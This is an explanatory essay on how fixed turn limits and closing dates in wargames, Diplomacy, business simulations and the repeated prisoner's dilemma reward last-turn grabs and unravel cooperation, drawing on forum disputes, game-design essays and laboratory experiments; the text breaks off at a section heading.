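# Fixed game endings in wargames and strategies that neglect what happens afterwards

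## How wargames end and what they leave out

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people make decisions for the opposing sides, and umpires or rules determine the results. Armed forces use wargames to train officers and test plans. Most games stop at a time the organizers chose beforehand, whether or not the imagined war is over. This changes how people play and limits what a sponsor can learn from the result.

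The US Army's 2012 annual game, for example, ran from June 3 to 8 at Carlisle Barracks in Pennsylvania, according to Piper's *Future Games gives leaders tools to chart Army's future* (2012). It set a US-led coalition against an opposing team ordered to try very hard to win. In one of its two scenarios, the coalition landed in a fictional country to protect refugees and fought Islamic militants armed by a hostile neighboring state. A week into the imagined war, according to Breaking Defense's *Islamic Militants Bloody US Forces In Big Army Wargame* (2012), the coalition had fifty dead and four hundred wounded. It had taken the two seaports it wanted but found the docks sabotaged, and the neighboring state was threatening to send in its regular army.

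When play stopped, the coalition had broken through to the refugee camps and begun to deliver aid, but its supply lines were thin and it had not beaten the militants. The game "didn't really end," Breaking Defense reported. The players ran out of time while American troops were still in the middle of a conflict that threatened to grow into a regional war. The Army's senior leaders were due to hear the final briefing that Friday.

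Ending the game early probably did little harm to the study of the Army's main concern, how to get troops to a distant country. The players found that landing without major ports requires a kind of floating pier, that the budget plans included only three, and that the game's other scenario, in the Pacific, needed some of them too. But the game could not show whether reaching the camps at the end of such thin supply lines was a good plan, because that depended on what the neighboring state did next.

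### What a wargame consists of

Military organizations define wargames differently. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) quotes a NATO definition that covers any simulation of a military operation that follows specific rules and procedures. That definition leaves out the players' decisions, which the ministry considered too important to omit, so it uses another in which those decisions and the course of events affect each other. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) adds that no real forces take part, which separates a wargame from a field exercise. The *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, from NATO Allied Command Transformation, also requires human players and classes a run in which software makes the decisions as computer-assisted analysis. That rule would exclude an experiment in which language models play every side, though a fixed ending raises the same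 difficulty there, that strategies may neglect what happens afterwards.

By custom Blue is the sponsor's own side and Red is its opponent. A third group, Control, runs the game. Play usually goes in turns, which the military also calls moves. Unlike a chess move, a wargame move stands for a definite period of time, as McHugh explains in *Fundamentals of War Gaming* (1966), and all forces can move at once. Players say what their forces will do during that period, Control decides the results and tells them, and they plan the next turn from the new situation.

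Control may rely on expert judgment, tables of odds or a computer model. McHugh gives a fighter closing on a bomber an 80 percent chance of detecting it, then a 90 percent chance of reaching a firing position, then a 70 percent chance of destroying it. A coarser game can replace the three steps with a single throw with a 50 percent chance of success, since 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 is about 0.5.

Some wargames produce points and a winner. In others, the players have goals, and a review afterwards covers whether they met them. "Score" can cover both, meaning the measure players or analysts use to judge how a side did.

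The British ministry sorts the uses of wargames into education and training, testing plans, and supporting senior leaders' decisions. Its account of a 1905 British game shows what testing plans can achieve and how much can depend on the length of play. Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months simulating a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the British army across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. In the game, only 22 ships were operating by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days, too late to save France. Britain then reworked its mobilization and crossing plans. Had Grierson stopped after a week, the game would have shown that the crossing was behind schedule, but perhaps not that the delay would lose the war.

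### How play stops

The simplest ending is a turn limit, which is often written into the players' goals. One of NATO Allied Command Transformation's sample goals is "Keep your leader alive until turn 5," which a player meets even if the leader dies on turn 6. Hobby wargames do something similar when they judge victory by comparison with history. In an example from Weuve and colleagues, the German player has "won" if Berlin holds out until October 1945, several months longer than it really did, even if German cities lie in ruins.

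Large professional games more often end because their scheduled time runs out. Robert Rubel of the US Naval War College explains why in an essay that Weuve and colleagues reprint as an appendix. Players are busy and their time is expensive, so organizers book them for a fixed period, perhaps three days, or two or three weeks for larger games. Rubel contrasts this with chess, which continues until checkmate, however long that takes.

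Play can also stop when a side reaches its objective, such as holding a town or destroying a set share of the enemy's air defenses. That gives players a clear task and analysts a clear result. Control can end the game too. McHugh allows the director to stop once the director thinks the game has served its purpose, which avoids playing out days that would teach the participants nothing.

The hours available limit how much of a war a game can cover. If players have four eight-hour days and each turn takes four hours to plan, decide and discuss, they can play eight turns. With one day of war per turn, the game covers eight days. To cover six months, each turn would have to stand for about three weeks, and battlefield commanders don't make decisions three weeks at a time. Games with several levels of command need detail for tactical play and usually a long stretch of time for strategic objectives.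 The wargame designers interviewed for Perla and Markowitz's *Wargaming Strategic Linkage* (2009) widely agreed that this is one of the main difficulties of such games.

Rubel reports that when a game falls behind schedule, directors almost always skip ahead in time to a later phase, and seldom stop with objectives unmet. The umpires must then assume all the decisions the players would have made in between, so the next round starts from a position the players did not reach through play.

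### Termination and truncation

A wargame ends by termination when something in the simulated war ends it, such as one side's surrender. It ends by truncation when a turn limit or closing date stops play, even though the war would have gone on.

Turn limits and closing dates therefore truncate a game unless the war ends first. A halt by Control usually does too, because Control stops the game when it has served its purpose, and the imagined war may be far from over. Ending a game when a side reaches its objective can either terminate or truncate it. A game that ends when Red surrenders terminates. A game that ends when Blue has driven off an attack on one town is truncated, because the attacker may come back next month, though it will look finished to everyone in the room. Even a surrender terminates only the situation that the designer chose to represent, since it can end a campaign and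 begin an occupation.

The difference matters because of what a plan is worth. Call the last point in time that the game plays out the horizon, T. Call the state of forces, territory, stocks and relations at that moment the final position. Then

**value of a plan = score up to T + worth of the final position**

or, in symbols, V = S + W. Here S is everything the plan gains, less everything it costs, up to T. W is what the final position can be expected to bring from T onward, allowing for the different ways the war might continue. The split involves no approximation. It cuts the gains and losses of one war at a date, and what happened before that date matters afterwards only through the position it left behind, as long as "position" includes such things as exhausted stocks and broken promises.

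A bounded exercise counts only S. It ranks two plans wrongly only when the plan with the lower score leaves the better position and the difference in W is larger than the difference in S. Suppose plan A scores 10 and leaves an overextended army in a position worth −8, while plan B scores 7 and leaves a position worth 1. The exercise puts A ahead by three points, but over the whole war B is better, by 8 to 2.

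A designer who leaves out W and counts only S ranks plans as if every final position were worth the same. Few officers would accept that assumption for the army in plan A. But W is hard to estimate, and a bad estimate can do more damage than none. In the Army's 2012 game, S would include the aid delivered and the casualties, and W would depend largely on whether the neighboring state attacked.

Counting only S has four effects. In a last-turn grab, a player makes a move that scores only because the opponent gets no further turn. In unraveling, defection spreads from the last round of a game to earlier ones, because each player expects no reward for cooperating. In a deadline gamble, a losing side takes a risk it would otherwise refuse, because defeat becomes final at a known time. Finally, a campaign game can omit whole phases of a war, such as occupation, insurgency or nuclear escalation,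 so no plan is penalized for the trouble it causes in them.

Leaving out a phase distorts the result even if nobody knows when play will stop. Grabs, unraveling and gambles happen only when players know or can guess which turn is last, which they usually can. NATO Allied Command Transformation advises organizers to brief players on the timing of the turns and the daily agenda. This is sensible for running an event, but it means everyone knows when the game will finish.

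### What the 2004 study of wargame failures says about endings

Designers of professional wargames have noticed parts of this problem. In *Wargame Pathologies*, a joint study by the Naval War College and CNA (a research organization that works for the US Navy), Weuve and colleagues divide a wargame into elements, such as objectives, scenario, rules and players, and list the ways each can fail. They define a healthy game narrowly, as one that meets its objectives, and a pathology as anything that prevents a game from doing so. By this definition, a game about the first week of a war is healthy if it informs its sponsor about that week, regardless of what would have happened in the second.

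The study addresses endings most directly in its discussion of scenarios. One failure it describes is a scenario that covers too little game time to explore the results of what the players did. Another is a scenario too large for the time available, which leaves players too little time to weigh courses of action. When the hours are fixed, a designer who lengthens the scenario to fix the first problem is likely to cause the second. The study gives no rule for balancing the two.

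The study's discussion of unstated victory conditions comes closer to the formula, though it does not use one. A scenario may tell players to defeat country Orange but not tell them to avoid starting a war with Red in the process, because the designers took that for common sense. Players then "win" by starting a global war. Weuve and colleagues find this especially common among players whose real jobs are more junior, who tend to focus on tactics. In the terms above, the players have maximized S, while the war with Red is part of W, which nobody counts. The designer can fix this by writing the condition down, but only for consequences that somebody thought of in advance.

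The study does not discuss endings in its treatment of rules, although a turn limit is itself a rule. The four failures it lists are rules that are wrong or incomplete, rules that are too complicated or odd to use, rules that do not match the objectives, and play that bores or annoys people.

Rubel's essay, one of the two appendices, has the longest passage on time, mostly about how links between cause and effect break when umpires skip ahead. Rubel suggests that institutions let some games stop early and schedule later games to continue them. The other appendix, a list Stephen Downes-Martin drew up at the Naval War College, includes ignoring the political consequences of the end state but has no entry for time limits. The study gives endings a sentence or two under scenarios and about a page in Rubel's essay, and it never discusses how people play when they know which turn is last.

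The study's section on players does include a related case, given as a warning that some players will exploit a flaw in a game's design to win every time. A naval officer was playing NAVTAG, a computerized game that the Navy once used for training. The program normally ran in two-minute turns but switched to 30-second turns when missiles were on their way. The officer kept the ship's radars off until the switch, then turned them on and fired at the incoming strike. No real enemy gives that warning. A player who knows the number of the last turn can also take advantage of the game's timing, even if the software has no flaw.

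## Moves that pay only on the last turn

Seizing ground on the last turn is the simplest way to exploit a known ending. The opponent cannot reply, and the score does not reflect what would have happened next to the troops holding that ground.

Suppose a bridge is worth 10 points to the side that holds it when the game ends. If Blue attacks, it takes the bridge with a probability of 0.6. If Red then has another turn, it retakes the bridge with a probability of 0.8. On the last turn, Blue's attack is worth 10 × 0.6 = 6 points. One turn earlier, Blue must take the bridge and then keep it, so the same attack is worth 10 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.2 points. The 4.8-point difference arises only because the game ends before Red can counterattack.

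### What the grab depends on

The grab is this effective because players know which turn is last, only the holder at the end scores, and Blue loses nothing when its troops die. Changing any of these conditions would change how effective it is.

Suppose the game lasts ten turns and a side scores 1 point for each turn it ends holding the bridge. An attack on the tenth turn is worth 0.6 points. An attack on the ninth is worth 0.6 for that turn and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the tenth, or 0.72 in all, so Blue no longer gains by waiting.

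Deducting points for losses helps less than one might expect. Suppose Blue loses 5 points if its force is destroyed, which happens if the attack fails or Red retakes the bridge. One turn before the end, the probability of losing the force is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88, and the attack is worth 1.2 − 4.4 = −3.2 points. On the last turn, only the 0.4 chance of a failed attack counts, because Red never gets to counterattack, and the attack is worth 6 − 2 = 4 points. More than half of the expected losses would come after the game ends, so the score omits them unless the designer also assigns a terminal value to the exposed force.

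| Rules | Attack on the last turn | Attack one turn earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points at the end, losses free | 6 | 1.2 |
| 1 point for each turn held, losses free | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 10 points at the end, a destroyed force costs 5 | 4 | −3.2 |

Players may also be unsure whether another turn will follow. If q is the probability that Red gets no reply, the original attack is worth 1.2 + 4.8q points, or 7.2q − 3.2 with losses counted. Blue therefore gains on average only if q is above about 0.44. If the game ends on the roll of a six, q is one sixth and the attack is worth −2 points.

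### The dispute over flag rushes

Players of Combat Mission, a series of computer games about small battles in the Second World War, argued over this move for years on the publisher's forum. In the early games a turn covered one minute, and flags marked important ground, with 300 points for a large flag and 100 for a small one. Dworkin (2001), in *Rush for the flag*, asked how the game treated the last turn, and another player answered that only the last one counted. A side that held a flag for 29 of 30 turns and then lost it got nothing for it. If both sides had troops near a flag, neither got its points, so a losing player could deny the opponent 300 points by moving a few men close to a large flag, without capturing it.

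joeski (2000), in *Am I being a sore loser*, had met an opponent who rushed hidden platoons forward on turn 23 of 25, and asked whether everyone did this. One reply gave a recipe. Fire smoke at the flag on the second-to-last turn, then run whatever is left towards it, including mortar teams, snipers and vehicle crews. The flag ends up contested even though the other player has held it for 29 turns with two full platoons, which would shoot the runners down once the smoke cleared. The same reply offered a test: "would I do this attack if there were 20 turns remaining?"

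A player could plan a whole game around a last-turn move onto the objectives. In *Extremely gamey tactics question*, tecumseh (2002) asked whether a defender could hide the infantry at the back of the map and rush every flag on turn 29. Such a move could also rescue a side that had been thoroughly beaten. A player in *Fighting to the last man and victory locations* describes an opponent who had lost three quarters of the infantry and every armored vehicle, but got a draw by moving a couple of the 36 remaining men into a victory zone on the final turn.

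Players disagreed about how much a rush was usually worth. Schoerner (2002), in *Tactics against a certain kind of enemy needed*, complained of losing games in the last minute to an opponent who kept a platoon or two hidden until then. Another player, bsd, gave an example in which one side has destroyed 500 points' worth of troops and holds the only large flag, for a total of 800 points, while the other side has 300. The game divides each figure by the total at stake, 1,100, which gives 73 percent to 27. The losing side then rushes the flag and makes it neutral, but loses another 300 points' worth of troops. The result becomes 57 percent to 21, and the winner's lead shrinks from 45 percentage points to 36.

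Redwolf, a player who had written a guide to the scoring, replied that a rush rarely changes the winner or the class of victory, which depends on the ratio between the scores. In bsd's example, the winner gives up 300 points for the flag and gains 300 for the extra kills, so the score stays at 800 to 300. A rush improves the ratio only if the rushing side loses few enough troops. In Redwolf's own example, the loser loses 120 points of troops to neutralize a 300-point flag, and the ratio falls from 7.3 to 6.1, which is still a crushing defeat. Combat Mission therefore behaved like the last row of the table. Counting losses penalized rushes that lost too many troops, but there was no penalty for survivors beside the flag when time ran out, even if they would soon have been killed.

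Many players thought the rush was legitimate. When iron_weasel (2002), in *My first last turn terrain grab has left me surely*, described losing an objective to a tank on the last turn, several replied that a defender who cannot keep the enemy off a flag never controlled it. One added that no officer could report such a place as secured. The bridge example supports this argument only in part. If Blue attacks and Red can reply, Red ends up holding the bridge with a probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88. Red's hold is worth 8.8 of the 10 points on average, so these players are right that it isn't worth all 10, but a game that stops before the reply gives Red an average of only 4.

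A player in Schoerner's thread made the same objection without the numbers, arguing that reaching a flag proves only that some enemy troops are in the area, and that the side holding it would usually wipe them out given three to five more minutes. Others pointed out that real units do dash for objectives, as American paratroopers did when they crossed the Waal at Nijmegen in 1944. The reply in iron_weasel's thread was that players object only to dashes by troops too weak to survive a few more turns. Sending a spare vehicle to an empty flag was less clear-cut. An opponent had accused Redwolf of a flag rush for doing so, but another player in the thread called the move perfectly reasonable, since a real commander might well send a small unit to occupy uncontested ground.

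Occasionally a game continued past its scheduled last turn. Hat Trick (2003) discussed a player called Vadr, who drove tanks onto an objective on turn 20, the last turn. A critic called Fionn condemned the move, arguing that a plan must not merely keep the enemy off a flag until the game ends, without regard to what comes after. But the move caused the program to add three turns, and the tanks survived them. Hat Trick thought this partly justified the move, but would have liked to know whether the tanks could have held for longer. It also considered a stricter test, whether a commander with no time limit would have chosen a different attack, but found it too subjective to settle a dispute.

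Forum threads are a poor guide to how often any of this happened, since people post about the games that annoyed them. One regular who played only quick, computer-generated battles said that rushes had mattered in fewer than 5 percent of them. The problem also occurs outside Combat Mission. In *Victory Conditions*, Horvo describes a defender in Battle Academy, another computer wargame, winning by hiding a unit and moving it onto an objective on the last turn. Horvo's remedy was to end the game as soon as the attacker had taken every objective.

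### Why designers keep turn limits

Some designers think a fixed limit is worth having despite its drawbacks. *Game Design #111 (2026)*, an essay by a designer of miniatures rules, concedes the main complaint, that players who know there is no next turn will leave troops totally exposed to grab an objective, which no commander would do. But it argues that a game with no limit is worse in one respect, because the safest plan is then to kill every enemy before collecting the objectives, so players ignore the mission. The essay favors a limit that players cannot predict exactly.

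In *Player-Driven Time Pressures*, the board wargame designer Tom Russell says fixed turn limits are useful in battles with a clear attacker, because they force the attacker to achieve something and give the defender a date to hold out until. But only a third of Russell's own wargames have them. In the rest, the pressure comes from an opponent who is close to winning.

In a comment on that essay, the designer Brian Train describes matching the number of turns to the length of the historical campaign, as in a game about Poland in 1939. Train's games about insurgencies have no turn limit and run until one side's support reaches zero. Historical length justifies a limit only if something other than defeat would have stopped the fighting at that point. The Polish campaign ended because Poland had lost, so if the Polish player does better, the limit again truncates a war that is still going on.

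### Diplomacy with a fixed final year

In the board game Diplomacy, the territory worth taking often belongs to an ally. Seven players, each running a European power from 1901, compete for 34 supply centers. They negotiate in private and then issue orders simultaneously, and their promises are not binding. A player who reaches 18 centers wins. Otherwise the survivors usually agree on a draw, but many tournaments end the game in a fixed year and score the players' positions.

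Diplomacy tournament games usually end in 1907, 1909 or 1911, according to *Tournament Diplomacy Player Guide* (Birsan, 2004). Edi Birsan, who has watched more than fifty tournaments, finds players far more cutthroat in the last two years than when they do not know when the game will end. He warns readers to guard against attacks by allies that would be suicidal if the game continued. He also finds that short games start more violently. When the game ends in 1907, France more often moves an army into Burgundy, beside Germany, in the first year. These are one observer's impressions, and he does not count betrayals by year, but the scoring makes them plausible.

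One common scoring rule in Diplomacy gives each player a share in proportion to the square of the number of centers they hold. Meta's FAIR Diplomacy Team (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, used it when testing the program Cicero against people in games that ended after 1908. Suppose four powers remain, with 9, 9, 8 and 8 centers. Each leader gets 81/290, or 28 percent. If one leader takes a center from the other in the final season, their shares become 34 percent and 22 percent. In a longer game, the victim could join the other two powers against the attacker.

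The final of the 2019 Online Diplomacy Championship had a fixed end in 1925, and by late 1915 two alliances of two had deadlocked. One finalist, writing in *ODC 2019 Tournament Start*, thought that outside a tournament the four would have agreed on a 9/9/8/8 draw many years before the end. Instead, Germany's player attacked Italy in the autumn of 1919, fearing that Italy would gain most from Russia's collapse and that there would be no time to restore the balance. In 1920 the player attacked Germany's ally France, with no hope of a lasting breakthrough, to take enough centers to hold a lead until 1925. Germany finished first, and the player says that neither attack would have happened without the fixed end.

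These attacks came five and six years before the last turn. A grab works only if the victim has too little time left to undo it, which in a slow game can be true years before the end. It is unclear from this case how much the fixed end date mattered, because a championship has only one winner and that alone is a reason to refuse a draw.

*Welfare Diplomacy (2023)*, a variant built for research on cooperation between AI systems, keeps the fixed ending but changes the score. Each year, players earn one point for each center they hold and lose one for each military unit. A player who keeps an extra unit through the winter to seize a center in the final year loses a point for the unit and earns one for the center, for no net gain. Its designers conjecture that players could disarm on a schedule that gives nobody a reason to attack. They also found significantly less conflict among their AI players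 than in the standard game, but the variant rewards disarmament directly, so the difference can't be attributed to yearly scoring alone.

### Spending that stops before the end

A known ending can distort play even when no opponent can retaliate. In the business simulations that management courses use to teach strategy, teams of students run rival companies for a set number of rounds. Instructors have traditionally graded teams on total profit after the last round, which is easy to calculate and explain.

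Suppose a research project costs $100,000 and raises profit by $40,000 in each of the next four rounds. With three rounds left, it returns $120,000 and makes money. With two left, it returns $80,000 and loses money. In a ten-round simulation, a team that wants the highest total profit should buy its last research project in round 7. Maintenance that prevents a costly breakdown in the following round is worth paying for until round 9, and advertising that sells goods at once pays even in round 10. Teams that reason this way cut the slowest investments first and finish with a good profit but an aging product.

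The grading rewards this, and some students will not notice, but experienced board gamers do. *The End Is Nigh! Game End Dynamics and how to use them* says that on a turn known to be the last, a player takes a few final points and won't invest in anything that needs another turn or two to produce a benefit. Its writer, a game designer, finds it fun to plan the last few moves exactly, and changed the rules of Eminent Domain so that everyone gets a full extra round after the end comes into sight. The designer's earlier game, Terra Prime, gives players points for the resources still aboard their ships when play stops. This small terminal value gives partial credit for plans that the ending cut short.

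### Real deadlines

A late advance in a wargame can be realistic. A force that expects a ceasefire has good reason to seize ground before it starts, because negotiations often begin from the line held on that day. In October 1973 the UN Security Council called on Israel and its Arab opponents to stop fighting within twelve hours. The fighting went on past the deadline, and Israeli forces encircled Egypt's Third Army, whose supplies then became a main subject of the talks.

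The case also shows that a real deadline may not hold. In the bridge example, q becomes the probability that the ceasefire stops Red from counterattacking. With losses counted, the attack is worth about 3.3 points if Blue's planners put q at 0.9, and about −1 if they put it at 0.3. A game that stops on the day of the ceasefire sets q to 1 without anyone having decided that the ceasefire would hold.

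A real end date does not always produce a late rush. On December 1, 2009, President Obama announced that American troops would start leaving Afghanistan in July 2011. *The Endgame* (Banerjee, Markovich and Seccia, 2018) reports that Taliban attacks rose sharply and then declined as the date approached. A last-turn grab would have meant a quiet period followed by a burst of attacks. One likely reason this didn't happen is that the departure would be gradual, and the Taliban and the Afghan government would still be fighting after it began. Obama also announced that he was sending 30,000 more American troops, which is another reason for fighting to have increased at first.

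One way to tell a real deadline from an artificial one is to ask what would prevent the other side's reply. In the imagined war, a monitored ceasefire or the departure of one side's army might prevent it, but the end of the organizers' booking would not. It also helps to ask who could know the date. A commander in the scenario may know that a ceasefire begins at noon on Friday, but not that the players have a final briefing then.

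If the deadline would exist in the real conflict, the scenario should include it as an event, and play should continue for at least one turn afterwards. Red can then break the ceasefire and face whatever political consequences Control thinks likely, and Blue has to supply the troops at the bridge. If Control can find no reason for Red to hold back once the deadline passes, the deadline was only the point at which the organizers chose to stop the game.

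## How a known last round undoes cooperation among people

Diplomacy players betray allies late in a game, just as Combat Mission players rush flags, because the other side has no turn left to respond. But if each ally expects the other to break the alliance on the last turn, each has a reason to betray the other one turn earlier, and cooperation can unravel from there back towards the start of the game.

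Economists study unraveling with a small game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and each player's points depend on both choices:

| Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns a player more whatever the partner does, 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Over ten rounds with the same partner, defecting can lose a player points in later rounds, because the partner can defect in return. Two players who cooperate throughout earn 30 points each, compared with 10 each if both always defect.

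### Working back from round ten

Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, cooperating until the player defects and then defecting in every remaining round. Cooperating in all ten rounds against this strategy earns 30 points. Defecting only in round 10 earns the most, 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, because there is no round 11 in which the partner can punish it. Defecting from round 9 onwards earns 24 + 5 + 1 = 30, the same as steady cooperation, and starting earlier earns less.

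The partner can do the same arithmetic. If the partner is going to defect in round 10, a player who also waits until round 10 earns 27 + 1 = 28 points, while one who defects from round 9 earns 30. Once both have moved to round 9, round 8 looks better, and so on:

| Partner defects from round | Points for defecting from the same round | Points for defecting one round earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 28 | 30 |
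| 9 | 26 | 28 |
| 8 | 24 | 26 |
| 5 | 18 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 |

If the partner defects from round m, a player who also defects from round m earns 2m + 8 points, and one who starts a round earlier earns 2m + 10. Starting earlier always gains 2 points, so players would keep moving their first defection to an earlier round. But each time the partner catches up, both are 2 points worse off than before. After ten such steps, both defect from round 1 and have lost 20 points each.

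Backward induction reaches the same result without assuming anything about the partner's plan. In round 10, defecting earns more regardless of what has happened so far. So nothing a player does in round 9 can change what happens in round 10, and defecting earns more in round 9 too. The argument continues back to round 1 and works for a game of any fixed length.

The argument for defecting from the start requires each player to be sure that the other will defect in round 10, sure that the other is sure of this, and so on for as many steps as there are rounds. The players must also agree on how many rounds there are. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small doubt about the number makes cooperation possible. In an experiment by Pedro Dal Bó (2005), people cooperated much more in the first round when chance determined the last round.

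### What people do

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran the first experiment on the game in 1950, with two economists as subjects, and saw more cooperation than the theory predicts. Later experiments also found cooperation, but their results differ on how it changes as players gain experience.

In 1986 Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported on 35 subjects who each played 25 ten-round games, changing partners after every game. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end. In the last five games, 95.6 percent of pairs cooperated until someone defected, and both players defected from then on, compared with 17.8 percent in the first five games. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) review this experiment in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and report that the average round in which players intended to defect fell from 9.2 in the 13th game to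 7.4 in the 25th. They treat these averages with some caution because Selten and Stoecker inferred part of the data from players' written comments and averaged over a group that changed from game to game.

James Andreoni and John Miller found the opposite in 1993. Their 14 subjects played 20 games of ten rounds each, keeping the same partner throughout each game. On average, they first defected at round 1.5 in the first game and at round 5.5 in the last, so they seemed to be learning to cooperate.

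To find out why the results conflicted, Embrey and colleagues reanalyzed the raw data from five earlier experiments, with 340 subjects, and ran a new one with 212 students at New York University. Each student played 20 or 30 games, each with a randomly chosen partner. The games lasted four or eight rounds, and the students knew which. In every version, two cooperators earned 51 points each and two defectors earned 39 each. In the mild version, a player who defected on a cooperator got 63 and the cooperator got 22. In the harsh version, they got 87 and 5.

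| Version | Confidence needed to start cooperating | Cooperation in round 1, games 1–15 | Cooperation in round 1, games 16–30 | Cooperation in the last round, games 16–30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harsh, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Harsh, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Mild, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Mild, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

In every version, cooperation had almost disappeared from the last round by the second half of the session. In the mild eight-round game, however, first-round cooperation rose with experience. The earlier experiments also found more first-round cooperation in longer games. By the final game in those experiments, 13 to 14 percent of subjects cooperated in the first round when the game had two rounds, 32 to 34 percent when it had four, and 63 to 93 percent when it had eight or ten.

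### Why longer games start better

Embrey and colleagues tested whether people cooperate more in long games because a longer game makes cooperation worth more while the risk of trying it stays the same. A player who cooperates first and meets a defector loses once and can then defect too, however many rounds remain. Many researchers had instead assumed that people cooperate more in long games because they cannot reason back through so many rounds.

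The second column of the table measures this trade-off. It assumes that the partner either plays grim trigger or always defects, and gives the probability of grim trigger at which a player would do equally well with either strategy. In the ten-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger earns 30 points against itself and 9 against a constant defector. Always defecting earns 14 and 10. If p is the probability that the partner plays grim trigger, the two are equal when

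30p + 9(1 − p) = 14p + 10(1 − p),

which gives p = 1/17, or about 6 percent. With four rounds p is 20 percent, and with two it is 100 percent. For N rounds, if T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R for joint cooperation, P for joint defection and S for cooperating with a defector, then

p = (P − S) / ((N − 1)(R − P) + (P − S) − (T − R)).

Embrey and colleagues chose their payoffs so that the harsh eight-round game and the mild four-round game would have the same p. They found no statistically detectable increase in round 1 cooperation in the eight-round game. There should have been one if people cooperate in long games because backward induction is hard. This is good evidence that the length of a game matters mainly because it changes the value of cooperating, at least for games of four to eight rounds.

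### How slowly the breakdown spreads

In the mild eight-round game, the average round of the first defection was 5.3 in both halves of the session because two changes canceled out. Many beginners defected early, went back to cooperating, and defected again. With practice they settled on what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies, cooperating as long as the partner does until some chosen round and defecting from then on. Such strategies fitted 57 percent of play in the first game and 89 percent in the last. Learning to play this way removes early defections, so it looks like learning to cooperate.

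Meanwhile, cooperation began to break down earlier, after about six of the eight rounds in early games and after four or five in later ones. Excluding pairs that failed to cooperate in round 1, the most common round for the first defection moved one round earlier every ten games. This follows the sequence in the table of points above, but far more slowly than the arithmetic suggests. It also explains why the older experiments disagree, since an experimenter who stops early may see mostly people learning not to defect at random.

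Laboratory experiments can't keep students playing for a thousand games, so Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated further play. In three of the four versions of the game, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent. In the mild eight-round version, cooperation in round 1 was still above 80 percent after 1,000 games, although it had fallen to 20 percent in round 4 and 9 percent in round 5. When the researchers gave the simulated players from that version the harsh payoffs, cooperation fell below 10 percent in fewer than 50 games. The payoffs therefore explained most of the difference in speed, and differences in how the players learned explained much less.

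Andrew Mao and colleagues (2017) came closer to observing the long run by paying 94 people to play up to 400 ten-round games online over twenty weekdays. Defection moved earlier at first, but play had mostly stabilized by the end of the first week. About 40 percent of the players never defected first, even though this cost them a significant amount of money. But in the simulations in Nachbar's *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1989), where strategies spread when they scored well, defectors eventually wiped out cooperation, though partial cooperation could last a long time first.

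### Doubts about the partner

One reason to cooperate in a game with a known end is that the partner might not be the calculating player the theory assumes. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) examines what happens when one player thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move.

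Suppose Row is selfish, and Column thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Row is a tit-for-tat player. If Row departs from tit-for-tat, Column learns that Row is selfish, and from then on both defect and earn 1 point a round. If Row keeps up the imitation, Column has reason to keep cooperating, and both can earn 3 points a round. So a selfish Row imitates tit-for-tat until so few rounds are left that the reputation is no longer worth protecting. Column may suspect this from the start and still do best by cooperating.

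Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and on the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 10 percent doubt, their formula gives 63 rounds from the end. In any equilibrium that cannot be improved on for both players, nobody defects before then, whether the game lasts 100 rounds or 1,000. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone.)

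This limit guarantees nothing for a ten-round game, but it is loose. Kreps and colleagues give an example in which the formula allows defection in any of the last ten rounds, though players should defect only in the last one. More surprisingly, they show that even if Column knows Row is selfish, Row has a reason to keep pretending otherwise as long as Row is unsure whether Column knows. Column then has a reason to pretend to believe it.

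Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model by varying the chance that a subject's partner was a computer playing tit-for-tat. People cooperated most when that chance was 50 percent, and they cooperated more with a partner they kept for ten rounds than with a new one every round. Andreoni and Miller concluded that the model predicted behavior well. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) concluded that neither reputation nor altruism alone could explain their results. Some of their subjects cooperated even in single-round games, where a reputation has no use, and altruism could not explain the pattern in repeated games.

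People also cooperate more because they slightly overestimate how cooperative others will be. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked subjects before each round how likely their partner was to cooperate. Some games lasted exactly eight rounds, and others had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. After seven rounds of joint cooperation, subjects put the chance that their partner would cooperate in the eighth below 60 percent if they knew it was the last round, and above 95 percent if the game might go on. Subjects who knew when the game would end therefore understood the effect of a last round, but they still expected somewhat more cooperation near the end than they got. About 80 percent of them kept cooperating for longer than would have paid best against the people they were playing.

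Two players have cooperated for the first eight rounds of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. One player thinks the other will cooperate to the end with probability p, unless provoked, and will otherwise defect from round 9. Defecting now gives an expected 6p + 2(1 − p) over the last two rounds, while cooperating once more and defecting in round 10 gives 8p + (1 − p). Waiting is better if p is above one third, which can be true even when the player thinks betrayal is more likely than not.

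### Whether people mean it

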